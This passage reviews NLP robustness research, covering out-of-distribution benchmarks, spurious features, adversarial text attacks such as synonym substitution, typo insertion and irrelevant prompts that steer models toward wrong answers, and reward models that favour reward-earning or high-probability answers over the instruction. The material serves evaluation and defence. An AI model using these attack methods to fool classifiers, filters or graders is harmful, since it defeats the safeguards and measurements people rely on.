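Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argued that the shifts in earlier benchmarks were too small. (A different group built Shortcut Suite.) Earlier benchmarks often paired IMDb with SST, for example, although both consist of film reviews. Their suite, BOSS, covers five tasks, each with one in-distribution dataset and three OOD datasets, for a total of 20.

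| Task | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon product reviews | DynaSent, SemEval, SST |
| Toxic comments | Civil Comments | AdvCivil, Implicit Hate, ToxiGen |
| Natural language inference | MultiNLI | ANLI, ContractNLI, WANLI |
| Named entities | Few-NERD | CoNLL, E-NER, WNUT |
| Finding answers in a passage | SQuAD | AdversarialQA, NewsQA, SearchQA |

The researchers wanted the in-distribution data to be large and varied, so that a model could learn the task and not just the patterns of one source. The out-of-distribution datasets had to come from different sources and differ in content. The researchers also wanted a hard shift, so they favoured datasets on which a model trained on the in-distribution data lost the most accuracy.

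For sentiment, they started with seven datasets and chose Amazon for training because its reviews cover 29 kinds of product. To compare the datasets' content, they used the SimCSE model to turn each text into a vector, averaged the vectors in each dataset, and calculated the cosine similarity between the averages. They then trained T5-large, a pretrained model, on the Amazon reviews. It scored 90.9% on the Amazon test set and had these results on the other six datasets.

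| Dataset | Text | Similarity to Amazon (maximum 100) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSC | Product reviews | 86.0 | 95.6 |
| DynaSent | Adversarial sentences | 57.3 | 47.4 |
| Yelp | Business reviews | 49.2 | 89.3 |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 36.7 | 92.7 |
| SST | Film reviews | 33.7 | 75.2 |
| SemEval | Tweets | 24.7 | 49.9 |

They kept DynaSent, SemEval and SST. The table does not show that less similar data make a harder test. DynaSent is closer to Amazon than Yelp is, yet accuracy on it was 42 points lower. DynaSent is probably hard more because people wrote sentences to fool a model than because the source changed. DSC and IMDb have no neutral reviews, which may explain why the model did better on them than on Amazon.

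BOSS cannot show how much accuracy a model typically loses on a new source, because the researchers selected datasets partly for how much accuracy dropped on them. Some of the loss may also come from differences in how the datasets are labeled. E-NER, a set of legal texts, puts all legal entities under "miscellaneous", so a model that recognized every name correctly could still receive a lower score.

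### What BOSS found

Yuan and colleagues trained many versions of their models, varying the model size, amount of data, number of training steps and number of trainable parameters. They plotted each version's OOD score against its in-distribution score. For sentiment, named entities and most of the toxicity data, the two rose together in roughly a straight line, with OOD scores rising more slowly. In question answering, OOD scores rose slowly up to a certain point and quickly after it.

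In natural language inference, out-of-distribution scores mostly fell before they rose. The researchers suggest that models first learn shortcuts such as word overlap and learn the task itself later. This is plausible, but the plots do not test it. In their main example, accuracy on ANLI stayed between about 28% and 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

The clearest exception was AdvCivil, which the researchers made by running automated attacks on ordinary comments. Models that did better on the original comments did worse on the altered ones. The researchers attribute this to growing reliance on spurious features that the attacks removed.

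They also compared fine-tuned small models with large language models of the time. The table compares the small models with GPT-3.5, whose prompt included a few in-distribution examples. Scores are accuracy for the first three tasks and F1, which penalizes both missed and wrong answers, for the others. The OOD columns show the average across each task's three datasets.

| | Small, in-distribution | Small, OOD | GPT-3.5, in-distribution | GPT-3.5, OOD |
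|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9 | 57.5 | 87.8 | 72.5 |
| Toxic comments | 88.6 | 59.6 | 60.2 | 70.4 |
| Inference | 89.4 | 45.5 | 68.1 | 49.5 |
| Named entities | 79.9 | 54.2 | 40.2 | 43.7 |
| Question answering | 93.1 | 50.8 | 82.8 | 55.1 |

The researchers conclude that small fine-tuned models are better on in-distribution data and large models are better on most OOD data. The OOD conclusion holds for text-davinci-003, which beat the small models on 9 of the 15 OOD datasets in this setting, but not for GPT-3.5, which beat them on only 7. GPT-3.5's higher averages come mainly from large gains on a few datasets, such as DynaSent, AdvCivil and SearchQA.

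Training methods designed for robustness helped little. Yuan and colleagues tried five, and only one improved on ordinary fine-tuning for more than half of the datasets. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had reported a similar result for images. Carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat the specialised methods on all seven datasets in its benchmark, DomainBed.

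WILDS, a 2021 benchmark by Koh and colleagues, takes its shifts from real uses of machine learning. One of its datasets contains tumour-detection slides from different hospitals. Its best-known text dataset is a version of Civil Comments that groups online comments by the gender, religion or race they mention, so evaluators can report worst-group accuracy as well as average accuracy.

### Good transfer that came from a shortcut

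A model can do well on shifted data and still rely on a shortcut. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, found this in reward models, which score answers so that developers can train another model on the scores. People can check whether a model wrote a good shopping list but may be unable to check advanced research, so the researchers asked whether a reward model trained on easy cases would judge hard ones correctly. They used shifts where they knew the right answers for both the training data and the shifted data, as a stand-in for shifts where nobody knows both.

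They made 69 shifts in eight categories. In each, a reward model learned from pairs of answers in one dataset, then had to pick the better answer in pairs from another, so guessing would score 50%. In some shifts, the two datasets simply differed a lot. A 30-billion-parameter model trained to judge Python programming answers was right on 84% of US history questions. Training on easy visual puzzles gave 75% accuracy on much harder ones.

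Researchers used other shifts to test for particular mistakes. In one simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks and not to write in capitals, even though writing in capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often failed on such questions, preferring the answer that earned the reward. The researchers found that the models tended to favour answers with low *perplexity*, meaning text to which a language model assigns high probability. Good answers can be more probable than bad ones in both Python and history, so this preference transfers well between the two subjects. It fails when the instruction requires something that people on the internet would rarely write.

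The exclamation-mark rule survives some shifts for the same reason. Clymer and colleagues think the preference for likely text only partly explains the good transfer. ChatGPT's style may have been another shared cue, because ChatGPT wrote only the worse answer in many of their datasets and a model could have learned to recognize its style.

To avoid giving credit for this preference, they subtract a baseline. Let S be the accuracy on the new dataset after training on the old one, T the best accuracy after training on the new dataset itself, and Z the accuracy of always choosing the less perplexing answer. Then

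elicitation = S/T

differential elicitation = (S − Z)/T

If S is 80%, T is 90% and Z is 70%, elicitation is 89%, but differential elicitation is only 11%, because the baseline achieves most of that success without any training on the task.

The GENIES benchmark consists of the 15 hardest distribution shifts. Methods that used the models' internal representations outperformed ordinary fine-tuning, but they still performed near chance or worse on 6 of the 15.

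### Effective robustness and accuracy on the line

A more accurate model usually does better on new data as well, so a high OOD score may reflect general skill. *Effective robustness* adjusts for this. It is a model's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy that its in-distribution accuracy would predict. The prediction comes from a line fitted to other models:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = m × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + c

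The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. It stretches differences near 0% and 100%, where a gain of one point is harder to achieve.

Suppose the fitted line has m = 0.8 and c = −0.5. For a model with 90% in-distribution accuracy, the line predicts 0.8 × 1.28 − 0.5 = 0.52, which converts back to 70% accuracy on the shifted data.

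| | In-distribution | Predicted OOD | Actual OOD | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 70% | 71% | +1 point |
| Model B | 80% | 57% | 65% | +8 points |

Model A is still the better choice for the new data because it gets more answers right. But Model B does much better on this data than its ordinary accuracy would suggest, so its training may be worth studying.

On many benchmarks, nearly all models lie close to such a line, a pattern researchers call *accuracy on the line*. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that Miller and colleagues found the pattern almost everywhere they looked. It also describes an explanation by Mania and Sra, in which a stronger model's advantage carries over to the new data under two conditions. The shift must be mild, so that each example is about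 as likely to occur in the new data as in the old, and the stronger model must rarely fail on an example that a weaker one gets right.

Models with the highest in-distribution scores generally did not do worse on new data. Many researchers took this as evidence that spurious features seldom do harm in practice, because models that gained accuracy by learning shortcuts should do worse on data where those shortcuts fail.

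### When a benchmark cannot expose shortcuts

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that most of these benchmarks lack the kind of shift that would make a shortcut fail, and so are *misspecified* as tests of reliance on spurious features. Stanford HAI's article about the work, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), gives the example of a chest X-ray dataset. Many of the images of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that looked for the tube would miss untreated patients. But if another hospital's images also came mostly from treated patients, the model would do well there too.

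*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a condition for a well-specified benchmark. In the out-of-distribution data, the correlation between the spurious feature and the label must either reverse or become weak enough relative to the noise.

The toy reviews show why it need not reverse. Suppose several models can judge the reviewer's verdict correctly 80% of the time, but each ignores the verdict and follows the exclamation mark on some share w of reviews. The mark is right 90% of the time in the training distribution and q of the time in the new data. Assuming that the share w is a random sample of the reviews, the accuracies are

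in-distribution: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.8 + 0.1w

OOD: 0.8(1 − w) + qw = 0.8 + (q − 0.8)w

| Share w that follows the mark | In-distribution | OOD, q = 0.85 | OOD, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 82.5% | 65% |
| 1 | 90% | 85% | 50% |

When q is 0.85, the model that relies entirely on the mark has the best score on both datasets, so a developer would choose it. Relying on the mark lowers OOD accuracy only when q is below 0.8, the accuracy of judging by the verdict. In the last column, q is 0.5, so the mark carries no information. There, the models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse on the new data.

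Salaudeen and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions hold, but they found it in most of the leading OOD datasets they examined. For future benchmarks, they recommend looking for natural interventions, which are events that change real data. A pandemic, for example, might make the word "positive" common in bad news. Stanford HAI adds that researchers should avoid averaging results across datasets or selecting models with tests that differ from the intended use.

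The slope of the line also depends on the models, so it is an imperfect test of a benchmark. If the toy models could judge the verdict correctly 95% of the time, following the mark would lower accuracy on both datasets, and the line would slope upwards even if the correlation had completely reversed. The slope would also be positive if the models differed much more in skill than in reliance on the mark. Teney and colleagues found that a more varied set of models produced other patterns, including negative slopes, on some real datasets.

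Wrong labels in the training data can also change how in-distribution accuracy relates to OOD accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained models on coloured images of handwritten digits, with a spurious correlation that was weaker in the test data. When few training labels were wrong, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy, but when many were wrong, they had lower OOD accuracy. PunctuatedSST-2 uses the same effect through its randomly flipped labels. On satellite images with noisy labels, the negative relation disappeared when the researchers stopped training before the models had fitted every wrong label.

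### Failures that disappear in the average

A benchmark may contain the right kind of shift in only part of its data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such parts with a method called OODSelect. They trained hundreds or thousands of models on each in-distribution dataset and recorded which OOD examples each model got right. The method then looks for a set of S examples, described by a list **s** with a 1 for each chosen example and a 0 for every other, that solves

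minimise corr(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the examples in **s**), with exactly S examples chosen

Because there are too many possible sets to try them all, OODSelect lets each entry in **s** take any value between 0 and 1, adjusts the values by gradient descent, and penalizes totals that differ from S. The researchers used one group of models to choose the examples and another to measure the correlation.

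They trained 710 models, including BERT and GPT-2, on their text dataset, the WILDS version of Civil Comments. Among 52,823 OOD comments, they found a subset of 25,000 on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to do worse (a correlation of about −0.3 or lower). For chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. The method does not always find a large subset. In PACS, a dataset of drawings and photographs, the largest subset with a clear negative correlation had 250 of 3,929 images.

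The correlation stayed strongly positive on random subsets. It was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so general difficulty does not explain the result. The researchers also argue that this rules out uniform label noise, but that seems too strong. When a label is wrong, a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be scored as wrong, while a poor model may match the label by chance. A group of mislabelled comments could therefore produce a negative correlation even if the models use no shortcut. Half of Civil Comments is unlikely to be mislabelled, but fewer errors could still account for part of the effect.

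The researchers softened their main claim before publication. In the preprint, they write that the positive correlation "is often" a result of combining different kinds of examples, but in the published NeurIPS version, they write that it "can be".

### The case for natural shifts

As Baek, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, accuracy on the line lets a developer who has no labelled data from a new source choose the model with the best in-distribution accuracy and expect it to do well there. A benchmark with deliberately reversed correlations might lead the developer to choose a model that does worse on the data it will receive.

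Some researchers argue that a correlation that holds across many real sources is not spurious. If exclamation marks accompanied praise on every website where a company planned to use its model, relying on them would make the model more accurate on every site. In their paper on aggregation, Salaudeen and colleagues reply that a correlation can persist because the same social bias affects every source, as with gender and occupation. A model can then score well on average and still make more errors about women in male-dominated jobs.

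Results on artificial shifts may also fail to carry over to natural ones. *ODP Bench* (2025) compares methods that try to predict a model's OOD performance on images. Most did well on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts.

Tests on natural shifts are therefore better for predicting a model's accuracy on similar data. They are much weaker evidence that the model does not use shortcuts, because a shortcut that still works on the new data does not lower the score. For example, a model trained on Amazon reviews that scores high on Yelp reviews will probably classify other Yelp reviews well, but it may be using shortcuts that work on both sites.

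### What counts as OOD for a model trained on the web

All these measures depend on the evaluator knowing the training distribution. This is at least partly possible for BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI, but developers train large language models on vast collections of text and mostly do not disclose their contents. BOSS uses public datasets, many of which may be in those collections along with their labels. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that it was unclear which of their datasets were really OOD for large models, and that their results might therefore be inflated.

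Evaluators have continued to use the label anyway. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists BOSS among the benchmarks that test language models on data unlike their training data. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) simply assumes that its two OOD datasets are OOD for the models it tests. *aiXamine* (2025), an evaluation service, includes a test with 9,592 sentences, some of which replace ordinary words with archaic ones such as "doth". Training data from the web probably includes plenty of archaic English, though perhaps few film reviews written in it.

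This uncertainty affects one of the OODSelect results. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models on the selected subsets, the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples was no longer negative. It was at least 0.62 for every dataset. The researchers warn against treating this as robustness, because they had not trained the models on either set. Both sets might be OOD, or both might have been in the models' web training data. Effective robustness has the same problem, because its value depends on which dataset the evaluator treats as in-distribution.

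The problem also occurs outside text. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of domain generalization requires an unseen test domain but does not mention pretrained weights, which may already contain information about that domain. The 2024 version recommends training from scratch or pretraining without labels, and using several test domains. Pretraining without separate labels protects less well against this problem in language models, because web text often contains the label. For example, a product review may appear next to its star rating.

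Evaluators can reduce the uncertainty by using questions written after a model's training data end. Yuan and colleagues regarded this difference in time as the only confirmed shift for large models. New questions ensure that the model has not memorised the exact question and answer, as rewritten copies of old benchmarks are also meant to do. But they do little to expose shortcuts, since a cue that went with the right answer last year will probably still do so next month. The developer's next model may also train on these questions, and they would then no longer rule out memorisation.

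Models with published training data allow a more direct check, because an evaluator can look up whether a dataset was included. In a 2025 study of sentence structure, Shaib and colleagues could do this for OLMo 2 but not for GPT-4o, so they called their GPT-4o results speculative. Even with a public corpus, searching for exact matches can miss paraphrases and translations. An evaluator who finds a text also cannot tell from that alone how strongly a cue in it correlates with the right answer across the rest of the corpus.

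Training a small model on controlled data gives the clearest answer. In their 2025 study of hallucinations, Wang, Dong and colleagues knew which of their invented people were new to a model and set the correlation between surnames and attributes themselves, so they could attribute the detectors' failures to that correlation. Evaluators don't have that control when they use new questions or a public corpus.

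The disadvantage is that a result from a small model may not hold for a large one. Wang and colleagues compared models of up to only a billion parameters, far smaller than current systems. On natural language inference in BOSS, OOD accuracy first fell and then rose as models improved, so someone who had tested only the weaker models would have expected it to keep falling.

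## Adversarial samples as a measure of robustness

A benchmark of shifted data measures a model's average performance on collected texts. Another way to test robustness is to look for inputs that the model gets wrong. These adversarial samples come from an automatic search, or from people who try to make the model fail while keeping the right answer clear.

### The average case and the worst case

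Let L(f(x), y) be 1 if a model f answers input x wrongly and 0 if it gives the right answer, y. Let P be the original distribution, Q a shifted one, and Δ(x) the set of versions of x that the evaluator permits, including x itself. Then

average-case loss = E over (x, y) from Q of L(f(x), y)

worst-case loss = E over (x, y) from P of [ max over x′ in Δ(x) of L(f(x′), y) ]

If a user's inputs resemble Q, she can use the average-case loss to estimate how many errors to expect. If the worst-case loss is low, then for most inputs no permitted edit will cause an error, no matter who chooses the edit or how rarely it occurs in practice. The worst-case loss does not measure the effect of edits outside Δ(x).

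In the toy film reviews, suppose the only permitted edit is to add or remove the final exclamation mark. The rule that "!" means positive then has a worst-case accuracy of 0% on any set of reviews, because one edit can make it wrong about any review. A model can also have low worst-case accuracy without relying on a shortcut. If every review has 100 permitted versions and a model misclassifies one version of each, its average accuracy over the versions is 99% but its worst-case accuracy is 0%.

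Evaluators can rarely test every altered version of an input. If each of ten words can be kept or replaced with one of five alternatives, there are about 60 million versions. Evaluators therefore have to search for versions that make the model fail, and this gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Each adversarial sample found proves a failure, but finding none may only mean that the search was weak.

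### Features that predict the label but break easily

Many researchers had regarded adversarial samples as oddities of high-dimensional data or of limited training sets. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that models fail on them because they have learned features that really do predict the label. They define a feature g as any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is

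- *useful* if E[ y · g(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0
- *robustly useful* if E[ min over x′ in Δ(x) of y · g(x′) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A *non-robust feature* is a useful feature that fails the robustness condition. For example, let g be the exclamation mark feature, equal to +1 for reviews that end in "!" and −1 for the rest. It agrees with the label on 900 of the 1,000 reviews, so the average of y · g(x) is 0.8. Someone who can add or remove the mark can make y · g(x) equal −1 for every review, which lowers the average to −1.

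Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, the researchers picked a target class and changed the pixels very slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the photograph with the target class, so a picture that looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

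The new classifier scored 63.3% when the targets were random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, each class had a fixed target, so every dog might be labeled "cat". A classifier that learned from the visible content would get unaltered photographs wrong, yet the new classifier still scored 43.7%. The tiny pixel changes must have carried information that also predicts the class in ordinary photographs.

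Ilyas and colleagues also use this idea to explain why an adversarial sample made for one model often fools another, since two models trained on similar data will probably learn similar non-robust features. They trained five network designs on the altered pictures. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the original classifier's adversarial samples.

### Samples that reflect a flaw in one model

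Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that every adversarial sample arises this way. They report that Nakkiran constructed samples that fool one model but don't transfer to others, and that a new classifier can't learn the task from these samples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such samples "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots in a particular set of model weights.

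*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of non-robust features: small patterns that are entangled with meaningful features, and dataset artefacts that are independent of them. The artefacts most closely resemble a spurious feature such as the exclamation mark.

An adversarial sample therefore does not by itself show that a model learned a spurious feature from its data. That explanation becomes more likely if the sample also causes errors in independently trained models, while a failure to transfer makes a flaw in the one model more likely. Transfer is still only suggestive, because the models may share a weakness that comes from their design.

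### From images to text

The relabelling experiment works because a change to an image can be too small for a person to see. Words don't allow such small changes. Gupta and colleagues explain that an attacker could add a little noise to the numbers that represent a word inside the model, but the nearest real word might mean something else. Every edit to a text is visible and might change the right answer, so the evaluator has to decide what Δ(x) contains, for example by limiting the share of words that may change. Someone also has to check the results.

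Part of the argument carries over to text, because text datasets also contain features that are useful but easy to break, such as the word "nobody" as a sign of contradiction in SNLI. Unlike the pixel patterns, these features are readable, so a person can name and test them directly. But the image results do not show how many of a language model's adversarial errors come from such features. A relabelling experiment on text would need edits that preserve the meaning of nearly every example, and automatic methods often change it.

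### Automatic word substitution

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu et al., 2021) introduces AdvGLUE, a benchmark built from five tasks in GLUE using 14 methods for producing adversarial text. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tests on which the best models of the time scored higher than people. A typical word-substitution method ranks the words by their importance to the model's answer and replaces the most important ones with near-synonyms until the answer changes. Other methods insert typos ("fo01ish"), restructure the sentence, or add a distraction such as a random web address.

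The researchers ran these searches against BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models, and kept a sample made for one only if it also fooled the other two. They rejected word-level samples with more than 15% of the words changed. Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining sample, and the researchers kept it only if at least four chose the original label. The test set has 4,978 examples, including added distractions and human-written items.

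ELECTRA, which the researchers had not attacked, averaged 93.2% on GLUE but only 41.7% on AdvGLUE. This drop shows that many of the samples exploit weaknesses that models share. DeBERTa, the best model on AdvGLUE, fell from 92.7% to 60.9%. The AdvGLUE scores of BERT (33.7%) and RoBERTa (50.2%) are harder to interpret, because the researchers had selected many of the samples because they fooled other versions of these two models.

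### People writing items that a model fails

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, had crowd workers search for adversarial samples. Each worker saw a short passage and a label, and tried to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but that a model would misclassify. The worker saw the model's probabilities after each attempt, and had up to five attempts in the first round and ten in later rounds. When the model made an error, two other people checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement.

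In one example, a goose runs onto a rugby pitch and the crowd chants its name. The hypothesis is that the crowd believed it knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model answered "neutral".

After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data and started again. The resulting dataset, ANLI, has three rounds.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
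| Model under attack | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Apparent errors (% of hypotheses) | 29.7 | 16.6 | 17.5 |
| Errors confirmed by other people (%) | 18.3 | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| Average attempts per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Attacked model's accuracy on the round's test set (%) | 0 | 19.3 | 20.4 |

BERT scored 0% in the first round because the test set contains only items it got wrong. In later rounds, workers faced a model picked at random from a group of RoBERTa models, so the group could still get some items right.

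People found errors without first suspecting a particular feature, but the errors have many causes. An expert who examined 1,500 of the items judged that 58% required outside facts or reasoning and 27% involved numbers or quantities. A model that relies on no shortcut can still fail on these because it lacks knowledge.

Examples written to fool a model can still contain new spurious cues. When Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on ANLI hypotheses, without the passages, it scored between 41.5% and 51.0% on the three test sets, compared with 33% for guessing. ANLI was still hard in 2023, when the best scores that Gupta and colleagues obtained with models fine-tuned on ordinary inference data were 66.0%, 53.5% and 49.6%.

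### Searching for irrelevant prompts

A search can also keep the question fixed and vary the text around it. *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi et al., 2026) searched for instructions that are unrelated to a task but still change how well a model does it. A language model proposed the prompts, and a filter rejected any containing words related to the task or to problem-solving. The search selected prompts using training and validation questions, and the paper reports results on separate test questions.

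Using one prompt for a whole benchmark is different from choosing the worst edit for each question. If p is a prompt, then

max over p of E[ L(f(p, x), y) ] ≤ E[ max over p of L(f(p, x), y) ]

The left side is the loss from the most harmful single prompt. The right side allows a different prompt for every question, so it is at least as large. The experiments used the single-prompt version and included searches for prompts that raise accuracy as well as prompts that lower it.

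The experiments tested four models on seven benchmarks of school and competition maths, medicine, science, general knowledge and murder mysteries. The table shows average accuracy in percent. The general prompts are standard ones such as "think step by step", and PromptWizard is a program that optimises a prompt for a given task.

| | Qwen3.5 0.8B | Llama 3.2 1B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
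| Best of seven general prompts | 43.8 | 37.9 | 49.4 | 60.1 |
| PromptWizard | 39.6 | 34.1 | 58.1 | 68.0 |
| Irrelevant prompt for each benchmark | 42.7 | 37.7 | 57.8 | 73.2 |
| One irrelevant prompt for all seven | 41.1 | 34.3 | 53.6 | 73.3 |

PromptWizard is the fairer comparison, because nobody tuned the general prompts on each benchmark. The irrelevant prompts did better than PromptWizard on average for three of the four models.

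Batorski and colleagues also searched for prompts that would steer a model towards a particular kind of answer, and compared them with direct instructions such as "Always pick the first answer". The figures are the percentage of answers that fit the target in selected cases.

| Target | Model | Direct instruction | Irrelevant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option (OpenBookQA) | OLMo 3 7B | 24.4 | 73.7 |
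| First option (GPQA) | Qwen3.5 27B | 92.2 | 99.7 |
| Wrong option (GPQA) | Qwen3.5 0.8B | 75.7 | 81.5 |
| Wrong option (OpenBookQA) | OLMo 3 7B | 86.6 | 46.4 |
| Even number (school maths) | Qwen3.5 27B | 89.5 | 68.9 |
| Prime number (school maths) | Qwen3.5 27B | 65.7 | 15.4 |

The irrelevant prompts beat the direct instruction in 10 of 12 comparisons for the first option, 7 of 12 for wrong options, and 6 of 12 for the three numerical targets. The researchers suggest that the effect grows with model size, but on Qwen3.5 27B the irrelevant prompts lost all three numerical comparisons by more than 20 points.

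Some of the successes also mean little. The smallest model gets about two-thirds of GPQA wrong under ordinary prompts, so 81.5% is a modest change. With the irrelevant prompts, all four models gave prime numbers 14% to 15% of the time, which may be close to the rate without steering. The first-option results are the strongest, but those prompts drew on themes of coming first, so they were somewhat related to the target even though they were unrelated to the questions.

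Most prompts worked only for the model and benchmark they were found on. A prompt found for OLMo on medical questions gave it 14.2% on school maths, while the prompt found for it on school maths gave 89.7%. Prompts transferred well only between the two maths benchmarks, and mainly for OLMo. This looks more like quirks of particular models than a feature that many models learned from similar data.

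Part of the gain in accuracy may come from the form of the answers. With the general prompts, Qwen3.5 27B scored from 47% to 83% on school maths, which seems too wide a range to reflect its arithmetic. Some prompts may have led to answers that the scoring program could not read. Meaningless strings with a short instruction about the answer format also did about as well on GPQA as readable irrelevant prompts (55.2% and 54.4% for the largest model). The strings were much worse at making that model choose the first option (56.7% compared with 99.7%), so wording mattered for that target.

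### How many samples are valid

The usual score for an automatic method is its *attack success rate* (ASR). Let C be the set of inputs that the model originally gets right, and x′ the edited version of x. Then

ASR = (number of x in C with f(x′) ≠ y) / |C|

A model with 90% accuracy and an ASR of 95% would get only 4.5% of inputs right under attack. But the formula assumes that y is still the right answer after the edit.

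Wang and colleagues recalculated the attack success rate for AdvGLUE, counting only the samples that passed their checks. The rate for TextFooler, a synonym-substitution method, fell from 95.4% to 9.0% on film-review sentiment and from 61.5% to 1.6% on MultiNLI. No method's recalculated rate was above 11% on any task.

The paper's claim that about 90% of the samples change the meaning or mislead people overstates the problem. Its breakdown shows that 60% to 80% of samples never reached the crowd workers, because they either didn't fool the other models or had too many changed words. Of the samples they did see, the workers disagreed on the label for 30% to 40% and gave another 20% to 30% a different label from the original. That leaves 30% to 50% with a clear and unchanged label, even after the limit on edited words had removed many of the crudest samples.

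Human authorship doesn't solve the problem. In the last two rounds of ANLI, other people confirmed only about half of the model's apparent errors.

Gupta and colleagues proposed a stricter attack success rate, which counts a sample only if the model gets it wrong, the right answer has not changed, and a detector does not flag it as an attack. They applied five attack methods to 19 fine-tuned models, using 100 examples each from MultiNLI and a news-classification dataset. GPT-4 judged whether the right answer had changed, with an estimated error rate of 10% to 20%. The detector was a BERT classifier trained on TextFooler's samples.

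For TextFooler against GPT2-XL on MultiNLI, the old formula gave 94.9% and the new one gave 6%. Changed labels and the detector both contribute to this drop. Three of the five methods changed the correct label about 40% of the time on MultiNLI, and one did so more often. A 40% rate of changed labels would only lower 94.9% to between 55% and 60%, so the detector must account for most of the drop.

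The 6% is therefore the result for a model with a defence trained on this attack. The detector also caught 40% to 84% of the samples from most of the other methods, while wrongly flagging 6.6% of ordinary MultiNLI examples. But none of the five methods was designed to evade it, and an attacker who knew about the detector could search for samples that fool both it and the model. The study shows that earlier success rates overstated the rate of valid errors, but it gives weaker evidence about how well such a defence would withstand attacks.

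### Why selection against one model is unfair to it

Suppose two models each get 80% of questions right and make their mistakes independently. If an evaluator keeps only the questions that model A gets wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 80%. If she keeps only the questions that B gets wrong, the scores are reversed, although neither model is better.

ANLI shows a milder form of this. RoBERTa did better than BERT on SNLI and MultiNLI, but on ANLI's third round, which workers wrote to defeat RoBERTa, it scored 20.4% to BERT's 33.4%. The two models were trained on nearly the same data.

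Phang, Chen and colleagues tested the effect with 18 models and four datasets in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They used a filter called AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations and removes the questions that most of the classifiers get right. They repeated the filtering with each model as the adversary, then compared all 18 models on the remaining questions.

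Stronger adversaries left harder questions for every model, but the ranking of models changed with the choice of adversary. Nearly every model fell several places when the filter used the same pretrained model, and none rose. Chance explains some of the instability, because every model scored between about 35% and 45% on MultiNLI after filtering with the strongest adversary, and a few questions could change the order.

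Human annotators had also agreed less on the remaining questions. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, but any of the three makes it less reliable to compare models against a single right answer. They recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the adversary to judge how hard a dataset is. Filtering with several different models at once might spread the disadvantage more evenly, but it would still tend to keep questions that people disagree about.

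### When to search and when to name a feature

A search is the better test when someone will try to make the system fail, or when a single failure would do serious harm. A person who wants to post abuse can try different spellings until one gets past a filter, so the filter's average accuracy on ordinary misspellings is a poor predictor of whether it will stop her. A search is also useful when nobody knows which feature to suspect, as long as people check the samples it finds.

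A test against a named feature is better than adversarial samples for measuring how much a model relies on that feature, comparing models, or checking whether retraining has helped. The evaluator can give every model the same inputs, chosen without reference to any model's errors, and knows what changed between the original and edited versions.

An adversarial search can help identify a feature to test. If many of the samples that fool a sentiment model contain an added negation, the evaluator can write new reviews with and without negation and compare the model's results. She needs new reviews because the search kept only the edits that caused errors, so its samples cannot show how often negation causes one.

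## Spurious features in reward models and model judges

Developers use language models to grade the answers of other models. One kind of grader, the reward model, produces scores for training other models. Another, the model judge, is prompted to pick the better of two answers, often in place of a human grader.

Most of the tests so far compare a model's output with a known right answer. A question such as how to prepare for a job interview has many good answers, so an evaluator can't check the score from a reward model or model judge that way. These graders' mistakes also spread to other models. A reward model that relies on exclamation marks teaches another model to write them, while a sentiment classifier with the same flaw only mislabels some reviews. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", among the cues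 that reward models can prefer.

### From longer answers to padding

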